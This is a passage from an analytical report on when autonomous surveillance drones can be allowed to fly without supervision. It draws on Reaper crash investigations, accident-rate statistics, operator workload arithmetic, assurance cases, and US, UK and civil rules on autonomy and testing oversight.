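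Some errors matter more than others. A supervisor who corrects 15 labels but introduces 20 errors does more good than harm if the 15 include a smuggler's boat and the 20 are ferries relabelled as tankers.

To use the sum for a real drone, testers must measure all three rates in service conditions. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. Measuring a catch rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 points takes roughly 92 machine errors. If the drone makes one error per 100 ships and labels 40 ships a day, collecting that many errors would take 230 patrols. Testers can save time by planting wrong labels on ships they have already identified, but if they plant too many, supervisors will expect errors and look harder than they would in service. Measuring a spoil rate of 0.2 per cent to within half its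 value takes longer than a planted-error test because it requires about 7,700 correct labels.

### Watching for hours

Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators during the Second World War showed that people detect fewer faint signals the longer they watch. In a later study, 68 participants did two watching tasks, with a complex decision task between them, on three consecutive days. Their hit rate fell in both watching tasks, which is consistent with fatigue, but they also responded faster and correctly dismissed more of the images that were not targets. Perhaps they had become less willing to report a target. A supervisor who changed in that way would catch fewer errors but also wrongly change fewer correct labels, so the net effect could be good or bad.

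Having little to do doesn't always make people perform worse. In a long simulated mission with a low workload, each participant supervised a network of uncrewed vehicles and paid less attention as the hours passed. The group did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in a busier experiment. The best performers coped with boredom by concentrating very hard or by switching between activities.

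An alert supervisor can also miss an error by accepting the software's answer without checking it. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied this dependence on automation alongside fading attention in people operating several simulated drones. The two problems need different remedies because a shorter shift helps someone who is tired but not someone who trusts the software too much. Testers can separate them by showing supervisors the same pictures with and without the software's label. If people recognise 90 per cent of tankers unaided but only 60 per cent when the software has labelled them ferries, the label caused the difference.

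Closer attention from the crew is not always enough to prevent a crash. On 18 November 2015 a Reaper crashed north of Kandahar in Afghanistan after an engine bearing failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the crew missed the accompanying high oil pressure because it set off no audible warning. They were at the end of their shift, but investigators found no evidence that rest or duty time was a factor. Other crews who recreated the conditions also missed the signs, so the first crew is unlikely to have been unusually careless. An audible alarm would probably have helped them more than an instruction to concentrate.

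Evidence from real flights is scarcer. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports on certified pilots observed during drone flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. At higher levels of autonomy, the aircraft strayed less from their planned waypoints, but there were few differences in how well the pilots followed the flight or understood what was happening. The study included only a few highly autonomous flights and a small group of similar pilots, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The flights also had a purpose and a destination, which made the pilots' task different from watching empty sea for ten hours.

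### One operator, many drones

Drone makers often promise that one operator will look after many aircraft. How many depends on how often each drone needs attention and for how long. If each patrol drone reports 40 ships in 24 hours and an operator takes a minute on average to check a report, the workload grows like this:

| Drones per operator | Share of time spent checking | Average wait before a check starts |
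|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 23 seconds |
| 20 | 56% | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 35 | 97% | 35 minutes |

The waits come from a simple queueing formula, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average checking time, where *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random and that some checks take much longer than others. Increasing the number of drones from 30 to 35 adds a sixth to the operator's work but makes the average wait seven times as long. Real waits would probably be longer, because several drones may reach the same fishing fleet at once, and no operator can stay busy 97 per cent of the time for a whole shift.

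A ratio such as "one operator to 20 drones" means little without a list of the operator's tasks, because a ship report can often wait five minutes but a drone on a collision course can't. It also helps to know when operators begin to lose track, before they make a mistake. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, gave pilots increasing numbers of drones to control, asked where particular ones were and timed how quickly their gaze responded. Testers could use the same method to limit how many patrol drones each operator controls, if they also check whether slower responses lead to more missed errors.

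More than one person still operates each large military drone. A pilot and a sensor operator fly one Reaper, and a Triton ground station has a crew of five.

### Taking over suddenly

On 11 February 2024 a Reaper took off automatically from an airfield in Africa. The automatic system had set the engine to full power, but the pilot had left the throttle lever at idle, contrary to the checklist. When the pilot switched to manual control 21 seconds after take-off, the lever's setting took effect and the engine lost power.

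In the crash described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, the sensor operator asked why the drone was climbing so slowly and then suspected a mechanical failure. The pilot began to open the throttle 22 seconds after taking control, declared an emergency and reached full throttle one second before the drone hit the ground. Investigators who recreated the flight in a simulator concluded that the right response within 18 seconds would probably have saved the drone.

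This pilot was watching only one drone and chose when to hand over, but still took 22 seconds. An operator called away from 19 other drones by an alarm would know less about the situation at the start, and might not know which command to send even if it could reach the aircraft in time. Handing over at a greater height would have allowed more time, but the crew's squadron was used to switching early because of airspace restrictions at its home base in New Mexico.

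Handing control from one crew to another can also go wrong. In a separate accident in November 2015, a Reaper with a failed generator diverted to a different landing crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate* reports that this crew tried to take control without calibrating its ground station for a Reaper. The drone went into reverse thrust, stalled and crashed.

### What the accident rates record

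Crashes of large drones provide far more data than any of these experiments. The US Air Force calls its most serious accidents Class A mishaps. They involve a death or permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft, or damage above a set cost ($2.5 million in fiscal year 2023). The lifetime rates below come from *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013), and the annual Class A rates come from *Air Force’s costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (Air Force Times, 2024).

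| Aircraft | Period | Mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator | Lifetime, as given in 2013 | 7.58 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Lifetime, as given in 2013 | 4.58 |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2016 | 3.58 |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 |
| All Air Force crewed aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 |

Drones have become safer since their early years, but not steadily: the 2023 mishap rate was the highest since 2016. A lifetime rate includes a fleet's worst early years, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate for a single year. More recent Air Force figures are better, though they combine crewed aircraft and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that 2025 had the fewest Class A mishaps in a decade and that the rate was even lower by late May 2026.

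Part of the gap in accident rates between drones and crewed aircraft may come from the drone fleets being newer, rather than from the absence of a pilot on board. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, point out that accident rates generally fall as a fleet gains experience. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack jets. But the Predator fleet began that period with 17,476 flight hours, and the A-10 fleet with nearly 3.8 million.

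Accidents are also too few to give precise rates. The Air Force lost six Reapers to accidents in fiscal 2023, which is compatible with a long-run average anywhere between about 2 and 13 a year. The rate for the RQ-4 Global Hawk is even less certain because its fleet is much smaller. One analysis of accidents over the ten years to 2003 included 38 involving Predators and only four involving Global Hawks. A single year's rate is almost useless for a fleet that flies 20,000 hours a year, because one crash gives a rate of 5 per 100,000 hours and a year without a crash gives zero.

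### People and equipment

The share of accidents that investigators attribute to people varies widely. Jaussi and Hoffmann collect several earlier analyses. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) gives figures for two US Army drones. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) examines reports from nine accident investigation organisations.

| Accidents | Share involving human error or human factors | Source |
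|---|---|---|
| 42 Predator and Global Hawk mishaps, 1993–2003 | 79% | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
| 95 Predator mishaps and near misses, 1997–2005 | 51% (crew only) | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
| 52 Predator and Reaper Class A mishaps, 2004–2012 | 42% | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
| Army Gray Eagle mishaps, five years to 2021 | 41% | Koch |
| Army Shadow mishaps, 2019–2021 | 40% | Koch |
| 77 accidents to medium or large drones, 12 years to 2024 | 55% | Grindley and colleagues |

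Much of the variation comes from what the analysts counted. Human factors can include poor training, bad management and confusing equipment as well as pilot error. An accident can also have more than one cause. Jaussi and Hoffmann describe a study of 15 Predator crashes in which analysts found human causes in 67 per cent, aircraft faults in 42 per cent and maintenance problems in 17 per cent, which adds up to 126 per cent. So if 55 per cent of accidents involve people, equipment alone didn't necessarily cause the other 45 per cent.

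A rise in the share of mishaps caused by human error may only mean that the equipment has improved. If equipment failures fall from 6 to 2 per 100,000 hours while human errors stay at 4, the human share rises from 40 to 67 per cent. For the Army's Shadow, however, the human share rose from 17 per cent in the previous three years to 40 per cent, while the rate of less severe mishaps (Classes B and C) nearly doubled over about the same period. Together, these changes suggest that human error did become more frequent. Crews may have been out of practice, since the fleet's annual flying hours had fallen by 60 per cent since 2017, but Koch mainly blames weak supervision and ignored checklists.

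### Why the records don't apply to a drone alone

A drone's accident rate depends on both the aircraft and its crew. When a crew notices a fault and brings the aircraft home, the flight doesn't count as an accident, so the rate doesn't show how many crashes there would have been without the crew.

A hypothetical fleet has 3 accidents per 100,000 hours, half from crew mistakes and half from faults that the crews failed to deal with. If crews never rescue a faulty drone, there are 1.5 dangerous faults per 100,000 hours, and removing the crews would halve the accident rate. If they rescue 90 per cent, there are 15 dangerous faults, and without crews (or an onboard fallback that does their job) the accident rate would be five times as high. The published record would look the same in both cases. Removing the crews would make this fleet safer only if they rescue fewer than half of the faulty drones.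 To find that out, someone has to record the rescues and estimate what would have happened without them.

Some faults will destroy a drone with or without human supervision. In December 2024 the propeller of a Reaper drone came loose from its engine over the Mediterranean. The U.S. Air Force report says the crew worked through several checklists for 16 minutes while the aircraft descended, then shut down the engine and ditched in the sea. The manufacturer suspected a worn retaining ring, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), but investigators couldn't recover the wreckage to confirm it.

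The records also combine accidents from different parts of a flight. Crews cause some accidents during take-off and landing, when a patrol drone would normally be in contact anyway, so those accidents are weak evidence about the hours in between. The Class A accident rate, which was about one every 34,000 flight hours for Air Force drones in 2023, also does not count bad intelligence.

### Crashes that crews caused

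On 3 September 2023, a Reaper was flying back to Africa from a mission in the Middle East when one of its two generators failed. The other could power the flight controls all the way home, but the satellite link would last only as long as the batteries. The pilot identified the failure correctly, then made mistakes on the checklist and calculated the remaining flying time as if both generators had failed. An operations supervisor added to the confusion by advising a generator reset, which crews should attempt only if they have judged the aircraft unrecoverable.

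The crew decided to crash the drone into the sea near an American vessel and set it to circle there. The batteries ran out, the link dropped, and the drone circled for more than two hours until it had no fuel. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, investigators concluded that the crew could have saved it at any time before the link failed by setting its emergency route back to the launch site. Software that flew the drone home by default after losing contact would probably have done better than the two-person crew.

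In one of Koch's examples, an Army crew made a similar mistake. They did not load the lost-link settings correctly or point an antenna at the ground station, and the drone ran out of fuel and ditched. At Syracuse, New York, a Reaper crew confused two levers and cut off the fuel. The drone hit the ground 21 seconds after losing power, according to Aerossurance's *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion*.

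These cases support the premise that supervisors add errors, but there are easier ways to prevent some of those errors than removing the supervisor. Taranto examined 88 Predator and Reaper mishaps involving human error and found no significant difference in the kinds of error between the two aircraft, which crews fly from the same type of ground station. Taranto concluded that requirements for human performance should be set for the station rather than the aircraft. A better-designed station could reduce the errors that crews add and leave crews free to catch the software's errors. Engineers can also make the safe choice automatic. For example, the software can keep the return route up to date unless someone deliberately changes it.

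### When the mission no longer makes sense

The sum counts only mistakes in the assigned task, but a drone can perform a task perfectly after it has stopped being worth doing. The patrol drone might spend four hours searching for a smuggler's boat that police stopped soon after take-off. Or it might pass an overturned hull with people in the water beside it, correctly report "unidentified vessel, about 12 metres long" and fly on to the next ship. Neither case would count as an error, but in the second almost anyone watching would abandon the patrol and call for a rescue.

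A supervisor needs less constant attention to notice that a mission is out of date than to check every label. One supervisor could review the purpose of each patrol every half-hour, and might manage many drones that way, but would need a working link to change the plan. If a drone will be out of contact for hours, planners can give its mission an expiry time, so that it goes home if nobody renews its orders within, say, six hours. This would eventually end the search for the smuggler, but the drone would help the people in the water only if someone had foreseen such a case and written a rule for it.

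A supervisor can also answer for what the drone does, which means explaining why it went where it did, admitting a mistake and changing the next patrol. It is fair to expect this only of people who had the information and the controls to act differently. The investigators of the September 2023 crash could reasonably blame the pilot and the operations supervisor, who had both. Someone on duty ashore during a two-hour outage has neither, and can't answer for a ship the drone mislabels in that time. That responsibility falls to whoever decided to send the drone, with its software and lost-link procedure, to a place where it was likely to lose contact. Regardless of legal liability, a coast guard should name that person before take-off, while it can still cancel the patrol.

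## Who permits unsupervised flight, and on what evidence

Whoever is responsible for sending a drone out of contact must first decide that it is reliable enough to fly that way. Testers can tell them how often it fails, but not how much failure is acceptable, because that depends on what harm a failure would do and to whom.

### Trustworthiness, trust and permission

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense treats trustworthiness as a feature of a system that testers can measure, and trust as a human attitude that varies with experience, training and personality. A trustworthy system has to perform well, safely and reliably. It should also report problems it can't handle and let people take control when something goes wrong. When a drone is out of contact, its warnings reach nobody and nobody can take over, so the onboard monitor and the lost-link procedure have to detect and handle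 problems instead.

Permission is a decision. Someone with authority allows a particular drone to make a particular kind of flight, and answers for the result.

People can trust a drone more or less than it deserves. The D-21's planners trusted its navigation because a pre-mission check found no fault, but they ran the check on a better computer than the drone's. The autonomous helicopter in California landed safely through dust that its test pilot considered impenetrable, so in that respect it deserved more trust than a cautious pilot would have given it.

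A good record doesn't guarantee permission either. Germany ordered the Euro Hawk, a version of the Global Hawk, to collect signals intelligence. It cancelled the programme in May 2013 after spending more than €500 million, largely because the defence ministry expected that certifying the drone for European civil airspace would cost about as much again. American Global Hawks had flown tens of thousands of hours by then, but this wasn't evidence that the drone could avoid airliners.

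A commander can also permit a flight without trusting the drone much. Sending a cheap drone that has an even chance of returning may be reasonable if its loss would harm nobody and the pictures are worth more than the aircraft.

### What a failure can cost

The acceptable failure rate is the rate of harm the authority will tolerate divided by the chance that a failure causes that harm. The same drone can therefore be reliable enough for one flight and far too unreliable for another.

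Suppose a falling patrol drone would kill anyone within an area of 200 square metres. Over a city with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.2 people on average. SORA, the risk assessment that European regulators use for many civil drone flights, aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. To meet that target over the city, the drone could crash no more than once per 200,000 flight hours. Over open sea, with one person per 100 square kilometres, it would meet the target even if it crashed every two hours.

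Over the sea, the owner's budget sets a stricter limit on crashes than public safety does. The Reaper that the US Air Force lost in the Mediterranean in 2024 cost about $13 million. At one loss per 1,000 flight hours, crashes would add about $13,000 to the cost of each hour, and nobody would buy such a drone. At the Air Force's 2023 rate of serious mishaps, crashes would add about $380 per hour, assuming every mishap destroyed the aircraft.

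The Tu-141 crash in Zagreb shows how easily a falling drone can threaten a city, though that drone may not have been on an intelligence mission.

If the patrol drone has a critical failure every 1,000 flight hours and one failure in 20 carries it over the border, it violates foreign airspace once per 20,000 hours on average. A fleet of 20 flying continuously would do so about every six weeks.

An actual or alleged airspace violation can have consequences far beyond the loss of the drone. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it had stayed over international waters. President Trump prepared strikes on Iran in response, then called them off. The drone's position is still in dispute, and nobody has established that faulty navigation or software played any part. Keeping a wide margin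 from foreign airspace therefore helps prevent actual crossings and also makes it harder for the other side to claim one.

**Captured equipment.** In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers described as a copy of the RQ-170, the American drone that Iran had captured in 2011. After the D-21 flew on into the Soviet Union in 1969, Soviet engineers studied the wreckage and designed their own version, the Voron, but never built it.

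Owners can limit what they lose with a drone by putting less on board, but if it stores its original images for analysts to check, whoever finds it can see them too. Public-key encryption helps prevent this. The drone carries only the key that encrypts the images, and the key that decrypts them stays ashore.

The harm done when a drone misses a smuggler depends on what the coast guard would have done without the drone. If the drone is an addition to the patrol boats, the smuggler is as likely to be caught as before. But if the coast guard has retired the boats to pay for the drone, a boat would have caught some of the smugglers the drone misses.

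The reason a warning failed can be hard to establish. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Early reports said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. A later assessment suggested that the attack drone had flown too low for them to detect. It is still not established whether the returning drone contributed to the failure.

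On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and reported on them to a ground commander. Helicopters then fired on the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. The US military's investigation blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew. The case shows that a drone can contribute to a wrongful strike without firing, but it provides no evidence about autonomous software because people interpreted the pictures.

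Software would face an extra difficulty because attackers are rare. Suppose one ship in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of attackers and 99 per cent of harmless ships. Among 100,000 ships, it flags 99 of the 100 attackers but also 999 harmless ships, so 91 per cent of its warnings are false. For 99 per cent of its warnings to be right, it could mislabel only about one harmless ship in 100,000. A patrol drone that sees 40 ships a day would need about 20 years without a false warning to demonstrate that error rate. A warning can justify a second look, but an authority that used it to justify force would be relying on accuracy that nobody could demonstrate in time.

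### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, does not cover unarmed drones. Its scope clause excludes "unarmed platforms, whether remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel", and makes no exception for autonomous ones. On a very literal reading, that wording omits drones that fly with no operator, but the clause also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The patrol drone would therefore fall outside the directive however long it flew alone.

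The boundary is less clear when a drone's reports are used to aim a weapon. Under the directive, a weapon system is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets but software finds, tracks or identifies candidates. If an unarmed drone runs that software and sends positions to a missile launcher, whether the directive covers the drone depends on whether it is part of the weapon system, a term the directive leaves to a separate dictionary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

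The weapons that the directive does cover face two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Each review needs the approval of all three of its members. At the second review, they check that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

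Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and some that defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

The directive also requires testers to check, after a weapon's initial operational testing, that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. They must test each new operating state as the Pentagon's test director requires, and a change in how the system moves between states may mean repeating operational tests on the whole system. If the patrol drone followed these rules, adding "climb" to its lost-link procedure would create a new state. Changing when it stops circling and flies home would alter a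 transition, which could affect its fuel, route and behaviour near the border.

The directive's definition of failure would be especially useful for drones out of contact, because it counts jamming, false signals and degraded communications among the causes. By this definition, a system that was jammed still failed, though its maker might prefer to leave the flight out of the reliability record because the enemy caused the problem. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

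Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

The 2025 guidebook acknowledges that the directive does not explicitly apply to non-weapon autonomy but recommends its principles as best practice for all autonomous systems. An unarmed drone is still subject to the Pentagon's ordinary testing rules, but it does not have to go before the senior reviewers, because a recommendation in a guidebook can't create that obligation.

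### British and international rules

British policy is broader. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) explicitly includes software that detects and recognises objects for intelligence and surveillance. If the ministry bought the patrol drone, the policy would cover its ship classifier, whether or not there was a weapon nearby.

The policy requires developers to define where the AI is meant to work and to limit its behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. They must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. If the AI replaces an existing method, they must also consider that method's targets, and it may be enough to show that the new system is at least as good overall.

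The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after precautions. An organisation within the ministry can approve uses with minor or moderate risk. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

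The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by a neural network, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It also requires users to monitor the AI's performance and the conditions around it. For a drone out of contact, that means monitoring on board during the flight and checking the logs afterwards.

These rules are demanding on paper, but the policy's cover note calls them in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. According to UK Defence Journal's account of the ministry's 2025 progress report, each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. That is progress, but it doesn't show that these officers can stop a popular project.

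The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is broader still, covering military AI in general and not only weapons. According to the guidebook, 58 countries have endorsed it, but Russia, China, Iran and India have not. It calls for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, but it is not legally binding. Deactivation is difficult for a drone that nobody can reach, unless an onboard monitor can do it.

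### Civil rules for flight beyond visual range

Civil aviation rules often don't bind government drones. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on international aviation, exempts military, customs and police aircraft from most of its provisions. It still forbids them to fly over another country without permission and requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. The European Union's aviation law also exempts coastguard and border-control flights, unless a member state chooses to include them.

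Civil rules are still a useful model. In the EU, an operator who wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Under SORA, the operator rates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting other aircraft, then combines the two ratings to get one of six risk levels. At low levels, the operator can often just declare that a precaution is in place. At higher levels, the authority requires supporting evidence, and for the most demanding requirements an independent party must check it.

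In the United States, the usual rules for small civil drones require a pilot or observer to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed standing rules for routine flights beyond visual range, at or below 400 feet (122 metres). These would suit parcel deliveries and pipeline inspections, but not a high-altitude intelligence drone such as the Global Hawk.

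A drone flying beyond visual range may still be supervised. A delivery company, for example, may watch one closely over a radio link from another city. Regulators permit that flight on the assumption that the link normally works and that losing it is an emergency. The patrol drone loses contact as part of its ordinary work, so its operator needs a separate argument for allowing it to fly during those hours.

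### Building the argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. Its makers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim even if the evidence for it is true.

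Suppose a coast guard claims that the patrol drone can spend up to two hours out of contact over a named area of sea without unacceptable harm. Part of its case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failures are rare | 3,000 hours without one | Half the hours came from older software | Count only the current version, or justify including the rest |
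| The drone stays on its side of the border | Tests and proofs of the monitor and backup | False navigation signals | Compare satellite and inertial positions, and keep 20 km away |
| It avoids other aircraft | Trials with aircraft that broadcast their position | Gliders and hobby drones may not broadcast | Fly only in airspace reserved for the drone |
| Its reports don't mislead | Trials of the classifier, including altered pictures and positions | The fishing fleet moves | Treat the ship's type as provisional |

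The second row relies on the border monitor's 20-kilometre margin. If the drone's position is right when contact ends, the monitor needs only 7.4 kilometres of that margin after two hours of inertial drift, and that distance also covers a false signal too slow to detect.

The table is more useful than a list of passed tests because it shows where the argument is weak. For example, nobody has shown that the drone can avoid a glider, so its safety depends on keeping gliders out of its airspace. But the structure of an assurance case can also make a weak argument look impressive, especially if the people writing it want a particular answer. The guidebook warns that large cases take a lot of work, become hard to manage, and don't produce an obvious figure for overall confidence. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* adds that real operating conditions can differ enough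 from field tests to undermine a case built on testing alone.

The case also has to stay current, because a software update or a new fishing season can undermine its claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it for as long as the system is in use. Maintenance is easy to neglect once the drone has permission to fly.

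### A permission for the patrol drone

Task-based certification is a way to grant permission in stages. Testers certify the system only for the tasks it has shown it can do. The guidebook compares this with human training, in which people qualify for some tasks before others. This approach suits a drone with uneven abilities, but someone still has to choose realistic scenarios and decide what counts as doing each task well.

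For the patrol drone, the first permission might read as follows.

| Condition | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A named area of sea, at least 20 km from the border, in reserved airspace | The drone hasn't shown that it can avoid aircraft that broadcast nothing |
| Weather and light | Wind up to 12 metres per second, visibility of at least 5 km, daylight | Tests stopped at these limits, apart from four nights |
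| Navigation | Satellite navigation working when contact ends | The border calculation starts from a correct position |
| Time out of contact | Two hours, then fly towards the nearest point with a link | Older reports are of little use for intercepting a boat |
| Reports | Position and measured length; type marked as provisional, with the image stored | The classifier may fail when ships change their habits |
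| Use of reports | No boarding or use of force on the drone's report alone | Most warnings about rare threats are false |
| Expiry | Three months, or any change to the flight software | The evidence applies to one version and one season |

The two-hour limit on outages is based on the mission rather than the drone's engine. A boat at 20 knots covers 74 kilometres in two hours, so after a longer outage the coast guard might be looking for it in the wrong place. A scientific survey of whales could use the same drone with a much longer limit.

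The person who approves unsupervised flight should know what risk remains. If the drone has one critical failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a two-hour communications outage is 0.2 per cent. Over 100 patrols with one such outage each, the chance of at least one failure during an outage is 18 per cent. If that chance of losing a drone unseen is too high, the coast guard should shorten the outages, fly fewer patrols or wait for better evidence.

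The permission also needs grounds for withdrawal, which should be written before the first failure creates pressure to explain it away. One border crossing should lead to immediate suspension, because the coast guard claimed that the monitor would prevent it. Evidence that the monitor failed to act when needed should also lead to immediate suspension. Ordinary critical failures need a different rule, since a drone that fails on average once per 1,000 hours will sometimes fail twice in that time by chance.

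Suppose the coast guard investigates every failure but suspends flights automatically after three failures in 1,000 hours. A drone exactly as reliable as claimed has about an 8 per cent chance of triggering the suspension in that time, while one that fails four times as often has a 76 per cent chance. Suspending flights after two failures would catch more bad drones but ground good ones much more often.

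Later permissions can add tasks. Enough successful night flights under supervision could support unsupervised flights at night, and tests against aircraft that broadcast nothing might allow the drone to leave reserved airspace. The coast guard could also withdraw permission for one task and keep it for another. If the classifier starts confusing ferries with tankers, the drone can stop reporting ship types and continue reporting positions and lengths.

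### Flying now, testing first or keeping a person

Commanders have a good argument for accepting less evidence than testers would like. If an enemy jams the link, they can only send an unsupervised drone, send a crew into danger or do without the information. Waiting for more evidence can also get people killed, for example if a convoy sails into an ambush that a drone might have spotted. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, makes a related case. It calls for forces to adopt AI faster than their adversaries do and includes operations in "denied and degraded environments" among the priorities.

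Comparing the drone with having no drone is fair, and it often favours flying. In the earlier example of 40 ships a day, a classifier that reported every label got about 37.3 right and 2.7 wrong. Flying is therefore better than not flying unless a wrong label does more than about 14 times as much harm as a right one does good. The drone should fly if a wrong label leads to a patrol boat inspecting a ferry, but having no report would be better if it could lead to a missile strike, because the harm would be far more than 14 times the good. The commander could also let the drone fly unsupervised for two hours instead of ten, or have it collect pictures without classifying anything.

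Testers reply that an emergency is the worst time for users to discover a fault. Developers know their own systems best, but they choose favourable conditions, believe in their design and need the sale. An independent team has less reason to excuse a failure and is more likely to try the conditions an enemy would choose. Gathering the evidence doesn't always take years, either. In good weather, 20 drones could fly 3,000 hours in just over six days. When the reliability claim is moderate, the obstacle may be that nobody set aside drones for testing, rather than a lack of time.

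That reply works less well for rare failures, or for a jammer the enemy has just introduced. In these cases, an authority can reasonably permit limited flights while it collects evidence, provided it records them as tests and doesn't treat the first few successes as proof.

Critics of autonomy object to both sides. They argue that even a drone that rarely fails may not recognise when its orders are wrong for the situation, as when it correctly reports the overturned hull and flies past. They also argue that people harmed by a decision are owed an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise, which statistics can't provide. Human Rights Watch was discussing weapons when it called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal and accountability concerns, but the argument also applies when the drone itself carries no weapon.

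This argument is convincing wherever a report may lead to an arrest, a boarding or a strike. It is much less convincing for holding an altitude or photographing empty water, where people can exercise their judgement by planning the flight and examining the results. The overturned hull is the difficult case because it needs a person's judgement at once, even though it doesn't involve the use of force. A drone could abandon its patrol and fly to where the link works whenever it detects a possible emergency, but this would cause many false alarms.

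Official policies don't settle how much human involvement is enough. According to a comparison by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Appropriate" leaves the decision to whoever signs the permission, so that person's evidence matters a great deal.

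### Who checks the evidence now

Independent checking has weakened in the United States since 2025. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major military systems and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people. The official reasons were duplication and cost. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield was at least part of the reason.

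Directive 3000.09 gives this office several duties for autonomous weapons, including setting standards for realistic tests and for the data that programmes collect in service. The cuts left far fewer people to carry out those duties. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that a government watchdog has since found that staff reductions let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Commanders can't plan around a weakness, such as a camera that fails in haze, if nobody has recorded it.

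The public now sees less test evidence as well. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending its public test reports. The Pentagon says the cuts to its test office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. The reports had covered unarmed systems such as the Triton, so the change also affects allies and researchers who want to compare a drone's record with its maker's claims. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published weakness helps an enemy, but officials could withhold the details of a jamming test and still publish how many flights took place and how many failed.

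The Pentagon has concentrated control over drones. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager position for uncrewed systems, reporting directly to top leadership. In October, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026) named the official in charge of that team's purchases.

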